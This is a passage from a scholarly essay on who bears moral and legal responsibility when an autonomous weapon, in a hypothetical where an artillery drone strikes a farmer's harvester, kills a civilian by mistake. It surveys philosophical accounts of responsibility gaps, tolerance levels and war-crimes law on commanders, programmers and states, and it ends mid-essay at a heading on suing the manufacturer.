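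In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, quote the case at the centre of it. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft had reasons for attacking, but they were not reasons that could justify it. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial in the pilot's place. He considers three candidates and rejects them all:

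- **The designers** set out to build a machine that learns from experience and acts in ways nobody scripted. If they succeeded, they could neither predict nor control the attack.
- **The commander** ordered the mission, but the machine chose the target. Sparrow compares this to an officer whose subordinate disobeys. The officer answers for the orders, not for the disobedience.
- **The machine** cannot be punished unless it has desires to frustrate or can suffer. A machine like that would probably be a full moral agent whose life mattered, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would bring no moral gain.

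Sparrow concludes that nobody may use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for each killing. He bases this requirement on the idea that even killing in war must show a kind of respect for the person killed, which includes somebody taking responsibility for the killing.

Matthias's argument applies to any machine whose behaviour people cannot predict, but Sparrow's applies only to a machine that acts for reasons of its own. As Himmelreich (2019) points out in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is hard to predict, using it is like using long-range artillery, and the officer who decides to fire remains responsible.

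The artillery drone is hard to predict in this way. People set its goal and firing rules, its recogniser is frozen, and it attacked the harvester because it mistook it for a gun. By Sparrow's own account, the commander can be responsible for that strike. Only Matthias's argument might imply that no one is responsible for it.

### Foreseeing a kind of error

Matthias's first step is true if predicting means knowing what the drone will do at every moment. But people rarely need that much foresight to be responsible for harm. A motorist who speeds through a village cannot know whether a child will step into the road, but is still to blame for hitting one.

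The commander could know that the drone will sometimes err, that it tends to mistake tracked farm machines for guns, or that it will strike this harvester at this moment. Nobody could have known the last. Knowing the first can't be enough for blame, because every weapon sometimes errs and commanders would then be culpable for every accident in every war. Moral responsibility therefore depends mostly on whether people knew, or should have known, that the drone was prone to this kind of error.

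Himmelreich argues that commanders will usually know enough to be morally responsible, because armed forces test weapons before using them and tell commanders how often the weapons fail. He also thinks people must know more when the stakes are higher and when their job is to make decisions that affect others. He admits that this does not prove any particular commander responsible.

How much the commander in the harvester case should have known depends on the testing. If the test report listed a high false-alarm rate for tracked farm machines, launching the drone over farmland in August was reckless. If testers had never shown the recogniser a harvester, the commander could not have known the rate, but would have been at fault for not asking what the tests had covered and whether the harvest had begun. If testers had sampled farmland at harvest time and found very few errors, the commander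 had no particular reason to expect this one.

### Control over a risk

Matthias's second step moves from a lack of prediction to a lack of control. Himmelreich tests it with an exact definition. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

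By this definition, a commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular building at a particular time controls whether the building is bombed. The artillery drone's commander does not control whether it strikes this harvester. If the wind had been different, the drone might have seen the harvester from another angle and flown on. But the commander does control whether the drone is in the air, and so whether anything in the square is at risk. Himmelreich calls this control over a probabilistic outcome.

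He supports the idea with an imaginary murderer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The murderer switches it on and it kills the first captive. The murderer controlled whether a captive died but not which one, yet nobody would think this makes him less responsible for the death.

Unlike the murderer, who wanted somebody to die, the commander did not want to hit a farmer, so Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and everyone knows the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. The team leader wanted everyone to survive and may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain the decision to the ranger's family. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, and it can include a duty to apologise. Being blameworthy requires more, such as recklessness or negligence.

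His account is convincing as far as it goes, but it does little to distinguish one commander from another. He describes the probabilistic outcome as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", which is true of any launch, so controlling that outcome amounts to controlling the decision to launch. In the earlier example of operating limits, a commander who searched the whole square for an hour could expect 9.9 wrongful strikes and one who applied every limit could expect 0.01, yet both controlled the launch. To judge them, we need to know how large a risk each took and for what purpose.

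The driver's relatives might also object that they want someone to be responsible for his death, not merely for a risk. Himmelreich answers that the commander's responsibility is based on the risk, even if people naturally describe it as responsibility for the death. Other philosophers would reject Matthias's third step, so that someone could be responsible for the death itself. Some hold that people can be responsible for results they no longer controlled if those results trace back to something they did control. For example, a drunk driver who cannot brake in time may still be responsible for the crash because he could have refused the drink. Others accept moral luck, the idea that people can be responsible for how things turn out even when that was partly chance.

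### Paying for harm without being to blame for it

Marino and Tamburrini reject the third step for a more practical reason. People have long held one another liable for harm they did not control. Parents may have to pay for damage their children do, pet owners for damage by their pets, and factory owners for damage by their workers. Manufacturers are liable for injuries even when nobody can clearly trace the cause to a decision they made. The old principle is that whoever takes the profit also takes the losses. The questions for learning machines are then which kinds of damage a society will tolerate and who should compensate the victims.

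Marino and Tamburrini accept that a lack of control can leave nobody morally responsible. They reply only that compensation doesn't depend on finding someone who is. The driver's family could receive money if the law of war or some national law contains a compensation scheme, but the payment would not mean that anybody had done wrong.

Some people will find that unsatisfying. Himmelreich cites the philosopher John Danaher's term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want a culprit punished but there isn't one. Such a gap alone is a doubtful reason to ban a weapon. A landslide or a blameless car accident can leave the same wish unmet, and punishing someone who does not deserve it would be worse than punishing no one.

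### Arming someone who cannot be trusted

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A twelve-year-old can choose and plan well enough that others are not fully responsible for what the child does, but not well enough for the child to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller agree that this can leave no one fully responsible. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, no one was fully responsible for it.

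But Simpson and Müller deny that the same is true of child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks. Simpson and Müller think its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for those killings. Negligence would be enough to make them responsible, even without Kony's motives. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets them drive off alone is responsible for what happens, even if the learner is almost competent.

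Schieman makes a similar argument in *The Soldier's Share* about a war crime committed by an adult. Steven Green was an American soldier whose unit deployed to Iraq in 2005. He and three others planned the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived its usual rules to enlist him despite his criminal record. Before the murders, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds Green fully to blame, and also blames the superiors who left him armed and on duty.

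The "soldier's share" in Schieman's title is the share of responsibility that normally falls on whoever pulls the trigger. Sparrow worries that it disappears when a machine does the shooting. Schieman replies that commanders already have a duty to judge whether the people they send to kill can tell fighters from civilians, and that this duty extends to machines. His example is Captor, an American naval mine of the late 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at them. It must sometimes have been wrong, since "every system has an error rate". The navy was responsible for laying it where few civilian ships would pass.

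Schieman suggests treating weapons that seem cleverer than they are the way the law treats teenagers. Societies let teenagers do less than they appear able to do, partly to protect everyone else, and armies should likewise give such weapons narrower tasks than they seem able to handle.

Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame commanders for choices that a machine made. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. This reply dismisses the objection too quickly. Green's superiors deserve blame because they had repeated, specific warnings about him. A drone's commander would be in a similar position if a test report had shown that the drone did badly with farm machinery, but without any such warning the comparison is much weaker. The comparison with child soldiers has the same problem. It is negligent to arm someone known to be incompetent, but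 a drone might pass every reasonable test, make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and still kill the driver.

### How reliable a system has to be

Simpson and Müller deal with well-tested weapons by means of the tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system is required to have. They explain it with a bridge. Suppose the bridge must stand for 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to +50°C, through earthquakes up to magnitude 5.0, with vehicles of up to 5 tons. Engineers must build it to that standard, a public official must check that they did, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If it collapses, who answers depends on why:

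- If someone drove a 7-ton lorry across it, the driver is responsible.
- If the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably the inspector is too.
- If the engineers met the legal standard but the standard was too low, and they had a good excuse for not knowing this, the public is responsible for having set it.
- If rain of a kind expected once in 300 years swept the bridge away, nobody is. A bridge strong enough to survive that would have used up money that could do more good elsewhere.

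Simpson and Müller describe the failures in the second group as inside the tolerance level, because they happen under conditions that the bridge was supposed to withstand, and someone is responsible for them. The flood is outside the tolerance level, because nobody was required to build the bridge to withstand it.

A drug is a better analogy for a learning-based weapon. Mefloquine prevents malaria, but it makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose regulators allow this in at most one patient in 1,000. A single case can't show whether the drug meets that standard. It would if 90 of 100,000 patients hallucinated, but not if 300 did.

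The drug also shows how responsibility differs from blame. Its maker sells it knowing that it will harm some people, so the maker is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation. But if the drug meets the standard, the maker is not to blame, because it did everything morality required.

When the scheme is applied to weapons, public authorities must set the tolerance level and enforce it, engineers must build the weapon to meet it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. If nobody fails, some civilians may still die, and nobody is to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller suggest, purely as an illustration, a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 enemy fighters. They acknowledge that having nobody to blame is also a gap, which they call a blameworthiness gap, but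 they argue that it can be morally acceptable.

The scheme is harder to apply to a single strike when a weapon falls short of its standard. Suppose the standard allows one false alarm per 1,000 non-targets. Over a campaign, the drones examine 100,000 non-targets and make 300 wrongful strikes instead of the permitted 100. The engineers are plainly at fault, but nobody can tell whether the strike that killed the harvester was one of the extra 200. At best, somebody can tell his family that a drone that met the standard would have had about a two-in-three chance of sparing him.

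### Whether the risk is fairly shared

All this holds only if it is permissible to allow any civilian deaths. Drivers who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept a small risk, but civilians in a war zone never agreed to the risk from armed drones. Simpson and Müller illustrate this objection with the world of *The Wind in the Willows*, a children's book about animals, in which only toads own cars. The moles and badgers risk being run over and get no benefit from the cars. In such a world, it seems, someone should be to blame for every accident, and the same might be true of drones that protect one side's soldiers by putting the other side's civilians at risk.

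They answer by comparing policies, in an example partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Save many by endangering some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
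| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe than they were, and they could reasonably object. The last policy is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think drones could be like this, removing the soldiers' risk and reducing the civilians' risk by less. Spreading the benefit equally would be better still, but drones can't do that.

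Simpson and Müller assume that without autonomous weapons, civilians would be attacked by human soldiers rather than live in peace. They require that a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed be lower with a force that includes autonomous weapons than with an all-human force, and also as low as technology allows. If both conditions hold, civilians gain from the weapons even though they never agreed to them, much as villagers gain from a dam that might burst but prevents worse floods.

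They expected some weapons to meet these conditions, including ones that pick out armoured vehicles and artillery, which tend to have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. The artillery drone has this kind of task, but nobody can yet say whether it would meet the conditions, because nobody has measured the human error rate that *r*₁ depends on.

Even with good figures, the first condition could be met while some people were treated unfairly. If drones made fewer wrongful strikes than soldiers overall but more on farmers, as in an earlier example, *r*₂ would be below *r*₁ for the average civilian, but the farmers would be treated like the million people in the third policy. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the condition ought to hold for each group at risk.

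The baseline is also open to dispute. If an army would never have sent soldiers into the square, because the guns were not worth their lives, then without the drone the civilians would have faced no ground attack. Simpson and Müller recognise a related danger, that such weapons may make governments more willing to go to war, and say that their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

### Sharing responsibility among many people

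A drone strike depends on many people, and each person's part may look minor by itself. Miller (2025) argues that they can be jointly responsible. In a joint action, each person does his or her part to reach a shared end that none could reach alone. In his example, a soldier reports a man digging some distance away, analysts study video and conclude that he is laying a bomb, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for his or her own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. A machine that takes over one of these tasks takes on no share of the responsibility, because it cannot act for moral reasons.

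Miller concludes that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons leaves no gap in moral responsibility. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon would have unpredictable results and used it anyway, they are responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In one of his examples, which is close to the harvester case, a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one and destroys it, and nobody can intervene.

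His account fits intended killings better than mistakes. The people behind the artillery drone all wanted to destroy guns. None of them wanted to destroy a harvester, so doing so was not the goal of their joint action. Their responsibility therefore has to come from their knowledge of the risk, which differs greatly from one person to the next. An engineer who knew that the training images contained no farm machinery knew much more about the risk than a technician who charged the batteries.

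When hundreds of people share responsibility, each of them may also feel that it belongs to nobody. After the Minab school strike, investigators reportedly found several separate failings, while the maker of the Maven software said that it was not responsible for the underlying data. Miller proposes designing jobs so that it is clear beforehand who is responsible. For instance, an army could require one named officer to compare the season, terrain and local vehicles with the conditions in the test report before any launch. If that officer had skipped the check in August, it would be clear who had failed the driver.

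*Meaningful human command* proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would authorise a weapon's actions beforehand, with time to think and experts to consult. The directive would cover situations that will unfold too fast or too slowly for people to follow. The paper's author, Kate Devitt, takes the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would refuse if they were ever unable to decide for themselves.

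Commanders would be responsible for what they signed only if they had made the decision freely, knew the relevant facts and were capable of judging them, which includes being able to reason about probabilities. A commander who had received partial or misleading information would not have given valid authority. Devitt also wants directives to cover what a weapon will not do, because commanders can be responsible for inaction too.

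Devitt acknowledges that decades of research have mostly failed to link medical directives to better results for patients, largely because real illnesses do not follow the course that people imagined when they signed. Devitt thinks weapons may be an easier case, since designers can restrict what weapons do and weapons, unlike patients, have no preferences that change. In an open environment, though, the trouble comes from events that nobody imagined, and a directive cannot list those any better than written rules can. A directive may be more useful as evidence of what the commander knew. If the directive for the square says that tests covered fields in spring, and the commander signed it in August, the signature shows that the commander knew the weapon had been tested in a different setting and season.

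### Measuring a person's share

Some of these proposals could go wrong by loading blame onto people who had little influence. Researchers call such people "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame when a system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure influence. Suppose a machine recommends whether to attack and a person decides. Let *Y* be the recommendation and *Z* what finally happens. The person's share is

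Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the outcome, which measures its uncertainty and is calculated as the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the machine's recommendation. The share is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the outcome and 1 if it has no bearing on it.

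Suppose the machine recommends attacking half of the objects it examines, and the operator follows its advice 90% of the time, whether or not it recommends an attack. Half of the objects are attacked, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. If the operator follows the advice 99% of the time, the share falls to 8%.

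Douer and Meyer then model a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. The operator's share depends most on how well each of them can tell targets from non-targets. If the machine is more than twice as good at this, by a standard measure of sensitivity, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers disagree strongly about how bad each kind of error is, because the operator then trusts the machine less. Douer and Meyer conclude that merely keeping a person in the loop can be misleading, since the person may change almost nothing.

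This is a useful warning about approval steps, but the number does not measure blame. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100%, while one who carefully checks every recommendation and finds them all correct has a share of 0%, the same as one who approves everything unread. Douer and Meyer present the share as a measure of causal responsibility averaged over many events, and it cannot show how much anyone contributed to a particular strike. The formula gives people a share of 0% for the artillery drone, which attacks without approval, because it leaves out the decision to launch.

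### One harvester, several verdicts

The accounts disagree most clearly when applied to the same death. Suppose the authorities require a false-alarm rate below 0.1% on farmland, and the drone meets this limit in its tests but strikes the harvester in August. In one version, testers sampled farmland only in spring, the drone's certificate says so, and the commander launched the drone without asking about the harvest. In the other, testers also sampled farmland in August, and everyone did their job properly.

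| Account | Tested only in spring | Also tested in August |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody is responsible | Nobody is responsible |
| Marino and Tamburrini | Army or maker could be liable | Army or maker could be liable |
| Simpson and Müller | Commander is to blame | Nobody is to blame, but compensation may be due |
| Himmelreich | Commander must answer for the risk and is probably to blame | Commander must answer for the risk but is probably not to blame |
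| Schieman | Commander is to blame | Commander is responsible, though it is unclear what for |
| Miller | Commander and others who knew of the missing season are jointly responsible | Those who knew the risk and accepted it are jointly responsible |
| Douer and Meyer | No human share in the choice of target | No human share in the choice of target |

In the first version, nearly everyone who thinks people can be morally responsible for such a strike would first hold the commander responsible, who ignored a written limit. It hardly matters whether one calls that negligence, a failure of command or a breach of the tolerance level. Matthias's argument leads to the wrong answer here, which is good evidence that moral responsibility requires less control than he claims.

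They disagree about the second version. Schieman claims that existing moral ideas are enough to settle the blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon, but he could not point to any failing by this commander. Miller would still hold people responsible, which he distinguishes from blaming them. Simpson and Müller's verdict seems the most plausible. The death is a terrible accident, the army owes the family an explanation and probably compensation, and nobody deserves punishment.

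By Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Suppose a careful pilot, seeing the harvester from the same angle, would also have mistaken it for a gun. The pilot would have had to answer for the strike, but few people would blame them for an honest and reasonable error, so using the drone has not removed any blame. If most pilots would have noticed the wheat stubble and turned away, a pilot who fired would have been to blame, and using the drone has removed that blame. The question is then why anyone approved a drone that performs worse than a pilot in that situation.

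### "Provably unavoidable" as an excuse

Englert and colleagues feared that governments would use their theorem to excuse unlawful killings. An army might argue that mathematicians have proved that no program can always choose correctly, that the strike on the harvester was therefore unavoidable, and that nobody can be blamed for failing to do the impossible.

The theorem by Englert and colleagues does not excuse the army. They proved that any program for judging other people's software must fail on some inputs, but this doesn't show that this drone had to fail on this harvester. The weaker claim, that some error was bound to happen over many missions, is probably true, but it counts against the army, because an army that is certain its drones will hit civilians knows more about the consequences of using them than one that only fears they will. The commander could also have decided not to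 use the drone, even though nobody could have made it perfect.

Miller applies the precautionary principle to cases like this. When people understand little about how a technology may fail, they should hold back, and those who go ahead anyway are responsible for the bad results. Wood defended unsupervised weapons in 2026 but agrees that failing to foresee a harm does not prove that one lacked control.

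The excuse that errors were unavoidable can still be honest. The maker of a good drug can truthfully say that some side effects were bound to occur, that regulators weighed them in advance, and that the drug met the standard. An army could say the same about a drone if somebody had set a fair tolerance level beforehand, tests had shown the drone met it, and the commander had stayed within the approved conditions. Whether the excuse holds would then depend on who set the tolerance level.

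The officials who set the tolerance level for a bridge's failure answer to the people who will drive across it, but those who set the level for a weapon's errors may answer only to the side that fires it. The harvester's driver may be a citizen of the enemy state, with no say in the decision. Simpson and Müller assign the task to governments and expect international organisations to hold badly run states to account, but they give governments little reason to be strict on behalf of foreigners. They suggest that the law might demand perfect reliability even if morality doesn't, because armies that had to answer for every error would have more reason to prevent them. An army that wants to plead unavoidable error should at least publish its tolerance level before a campaign and its count of wrongful strikes afterwards, since a level chosen after a strike could excuse any error.

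## How the law assigns responsibility for a wrongful strike

Someone can be morally to blame for the death of the harvester's driver without having committed a crime. A state or a manufacturer may owe compensation even when nobody is guilty of anything. Different rules apply to the artillery drone's commander, its programmers, the state that uses it and the company that makes it, and an error by learned software causes a different difficulty under each set of rules.

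A criminal conviction requires more than helping to cause a death. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causation, a matter of fact, from attribution, a judgement about who should bear legal responsibility. Attribution requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to prove when a machine's behaviour is unpredictable.

### The commander's state of mind

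A war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which courts can punish individuals. Prosecutors must prove both a prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians, and a guilty state of mind (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians differently. Under Additional Protocol I, the attacker must act "wilfully" and the attack must kill or injure civilians. Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, the attacker must "intentionally" direct an attack at civilians, but nobody has to be hurt. The driver's death meets the protocol's harm requirement, so the commander's guilt would depend mainly on state of mind.

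| State of mind | Example in the harvester case | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The commander sets the drone to attack farmers | War crime | War crime |
| Indirect intent | The commander wants only guns destroyed but is practically certain that the drone will attack farmers | War crime | War crime |
| Recklessness | The commander foresees an unjustifiable risk to farmers and launches anyway | War crime, according to the ICRC and international tribunals | Not a war crime, according to many scholars |
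| Negligence | The commander never thinks about the harvest but should have | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

Many European legal systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, a state of mind in which someone foresees a likely harm and accepts it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Rome Statute covers it. Under their national laws, some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while in others a careless commander faces only disciplinary measures.

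Suppose again that testers sampled farmland only in spring and the commander launched the drone in August without asking about the harvest. The commander is to blame under nearly every account of moral responsibility, but this is negligence, which is probably not a war crime under either treaty. If the commander had read the drone's certificate, thought about the harvesters and launched anyway, that could be recklessness, and a conviction might depend on which treaty the court applied.

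Failing to take precautions, such as checking whether the harvest has begun, violates the law of war but is not itself a war crime. Prosecutors can use the failure as evidence of what the commander intended.

An honest mistake of fact can also prevent a conviction. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he believes it is an enemy tank. Even if his belief was grossly negligent, he has not committed a war crime, because he did not intend to attack an ambulance.

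This rule is awkward to apply to the drone. The recogniser mislabelled the harvester, but software has no state of mind for a court to examine, and the commander had no belief about that harvester. A court would instead look at what the commander believed about the drone. It would treat an honest belief that the drone hardly ever attacks farm machines much like the soldier's mistake. If the commander had received a test report showing that the drone often did so, the court would have good reason to doubt that the belief was honest.

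### Knowingly accepting an error rate

Testers can measure a recogniser's false-alarm rate before launch, so a commander may know roughly how many wrongful strikes to expect. Whether launching anyway counts as intent depends partly on that number. In the earlier example with 990 non-targets, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a chance of over 99.9% that the drones will make at least one wrongful strike. A commander who knows this can be practically certain of a wrongful strike, which is the standard for indirect intent. If the rate is 0.001%, the chance is about 1%, which is far below practical certainty.

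If a commander deploys a weapon that wrongly strikes in 0.1% of engagements, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in 1,000 engagements is 63%. The Rome Statute requires awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and 63% seems too low to meet that standard. The commander could still be guilty of recklessness under Additional Protocol I if the mission did not justify the risk.

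Certainty alone cannot be the test, though, because any error rate makes a wrongful strike nearly certain over enough missions. A general who orders a thousand missions with the best recogniser, whose error rate is 0.001%, should expect about ten wrongful strikes and is practically certain of at least one. The commander of each mission faces a risk of only 1%. It would be strange to convict the general for a series of missions that were each acceptably safe.

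The rule of proportionality also lets attackers accept some civilian deaths that they foresee. A gunner who shells an ammunition depot, knowing that the blast will kill a night watchman, has not necessarily committed a crime. A defence lawyer could argue that false alarms are also a foreseen side effect of attacking guns. A prosecutor could reply that the drone, unlike the gunner, aims at a civilian object, the harvester.

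Which argument is better depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole mission is one attack, the false alarms look like side effects, but if each strike is a separate attack, the strike on the harvester was directed at a civilian object. Bo and colleagues describe a similar question as unsettled: whether sending an autonomous weapon against several distinct targets without further human approval can be a single attack on a specific military objective.

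Even if the lawyer is right, a high error rate could make the mission unlawful. Drones expected to make 9.9 wrongful strikes for every 9.5 correct ones might well cause excessive harm. The Rome Statute sets a higher standard than the protocol, since a conviction requires the expected harm to be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage.

Lawyers also disagree about how much the commander has to know. Some want users to understand how the weapon reaches its results, while others think it is enough to know its likely effects in a particular attack. Bo and colleagues think commanders may generally rely on developers and testers to have done their work in good faith. If a legal review approves the drone only for certain conditions and the manual lists them, using it in other conditions can be evidence of intent or knowledge.

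A commander who reads the weapon's test report and launches anyway may be reckless, while one who never opens it may be only negligent and escape prosecution. This gives commanders an unwelcome incentive not to read the report. Courts could treat deliberate ignorance more severely than negligence, but prosecutors would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

It is also hard to assign responsibility to a person who watches the drone and fails to stop it. Some national laws treat failing to prevent a crime as committing it if the person had a duty to act, but the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule for such failures. In a 2025 reply to Heller, Bo expects such failures to become more important, because people will increasingly supervise machines instead of launching each attack themselves.

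### Responsibility for subordinates

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is also criminally responsible for war crimes committed by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit such crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or report them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so this rule seems well suited to a commander who never asked about the harvest.

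However, lawyers developed the rule for human subordinates, and it requires the subordinate to have committed a crime. The drone cannot have a guilty mind, and punishing it would be pointless. According to Heller, nearly all scholars therefore agree that commanders cannot be responsible under the rule for the acts of machines. The exceptions are Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who have written about autonomous cyber weapons.

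Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander has effective control over an autonomous weapon when people monitor it constantly and can correct it or shut it down. Commanders are liable only for subordinates under their effective control. If this rule were extended to machines, the commander of a closely supervised drone could be liable while, perversely, one who sent a drone beyond radio range might not be. More usefully, they suggest that a commander could be negligent for failing to install an available update that would make the weapon more accurate.

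The ordinary rule still works when a person uses a drone to commit a crime. If a technician deliberately loads software that attacks farmers, a commander who should have known and did nothing could be liable, even if investigators never identify the technician. In 2006, trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in Naser Orić's case that prosecutors need not identify the culprits if they can show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. Appeal judges overturned Orić's conviction in 2008.

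Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create a special gap in command responsibility only in one very rare case, when somebody is guilty but cannot be identified and belongs to a group outside every chain of command. That conclusion is persuasive when somebody has committed a crime. In the harvester case, probably nobody below the commander has committed one, so there is no crime for the commander to answer for.

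### When a programmer is in control

Programmers may influence the strike more than the commander does, but they work far away and long before it happens. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars to examine whether programmers could be guilty as direct perpetrators. The main difficulty is causation, the link between what a programmer did and the death. Bo's basic test is whether the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether the risk fell within the programmer's "functional obligations", roughly the duties of the job.

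According to Bo, if a self-driving car misidentifies an object because its algorithm is inadequate, the programmer might be criminally responsible. But if the error occurs because people labelled the training images wrongly, the programmer arguably could not foresee it and did not control what the car did.

This distinction is less clear for the harvester. The training images may all have been labeled correctly but included no harvesters. A programmer whose job included choosing the images could have foreseen that farmland changes at harvest time. Wrong labels can be foreseeable too, since anyone who had seen the expletives that volunteers wrote on the Maven project's images had good reason to check the other labels.

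A programmer who meets Bo's test can be convicted of a war crime only if they also had a guilty state of mind, and carelessness is not enough under either treaty. Their conduct must also have been connected with an armed conflict. A programmer who finished the recogniser two years before the war could argue that it was not, but one who updated it during the war would find this harder.

Prosecutors might instead charge a programmer with aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime. Heller imagines an autonomous weapon that kills policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know about this flaw, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer. He therefore argues that when many people are involved in a strike, it may be easier to find one who had the necessary knowledge.

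Heller's solution faces two obstacles. The Rome Statute requires an aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a programmer who hid a flaw to meet a deadline had another purpose. Aiding also normally requires someone else to have committed the crime, and the officer in this example had no guilty mind. Prosecuting the programmer as a perpetrator would avoid both obstacles but would raise the problem of causation again.

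In practice, prosecutors may charge whoever was closest to the machine. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Bo reports that American accident investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, who had allegedly been streaming television. Prosecutors charged the driver but ended their criminal investigation of Uber.

Bo cites research showing that as automated systems took over more of the flying, people continued to hold pilots responsible for accidents. Bo fears that courts will likewise blame the operators of AI-enabled weapons for errors that began elsewhere. A conviction would make it look as if someone had answered for the strike, but the people who could have prevented it would have little reason to change what they do.

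### What the state owes

A state can be responsible even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Someone whose conduct counts as the state's, such as a soldier, must have violated one of the state's international obligations, either by acting or by failing to act. These obligations include every rule of humanitarian law that binds the state. The commander who never asked about the harvest may have violated the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, in which case the state would owe reparation.

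A private programmer's conduct counts as the state's if the programmer works under the state's instructions, direction or control. Otherwise, the state may still be responsible for its own failings, such as approving a drone without a proper legal review.

A state must take "constant care" to spare civilians. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, finds little guidance on what this requires. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN tribunal wrote that the obligation to do everything feasible "is high but not absolute". Hua argues that the law does not clearly require any minimum of human control over a learning weapon. A rule that people must approve every attack could increase civilian deaths if the weapon understood the situation better than they did.

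Hua instead adopts the lawyer Alan Schuller's test of whether a weapon's compliance with humanitarian law is reasonably predictable. Hua goes further, arguing that if engineers can program a weapon to minimise civilian harm, the principle of military necessity requires them to make its compliance as predictable as they can.

Schuller's test suits the artillery drone because its recogniser no longer learns. Hua is mainly concerned with weapons that keep learning in use, and the test would be much harder for them to pass. Hua accepts that nobody may be criminally responsible when such a weapon fails in an unforeseeable way, so he concentrates on preventing failures.

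State responsibility also has a gap. Suppose testers had also sampled farmland in August and the commander had taken every feasible precaution, but the drone still struck the harvester. The state may not have violated any obligation. Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts* that nobody is liable for unintended, lawful harm in war, however many civilians suffer. International law also gives those civilians no individual remedy. Even when a state has violated the law, another state must usually bring the claim, and the driver's family cannot force it to.

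A weapon that rewrites its own rules also raises the question of who counts as having carried out its attacks. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who doubts that an attack caused by a system failure is always the act of the person who launched it. The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska has proposed treating weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework as agents of the state that uses them. The state would then be responsible for the weapons' actions much as it is for its soldiers' actions.

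This would prevent a state from disowning an attack by arguing that no human chose it. It adds little for the artillery drone, whose launch is already a soldier's act. It also leaves the other gap open, because an honest and reasonable mistake by a state's agent may not violate any obligation.

### Suing the manufacturer

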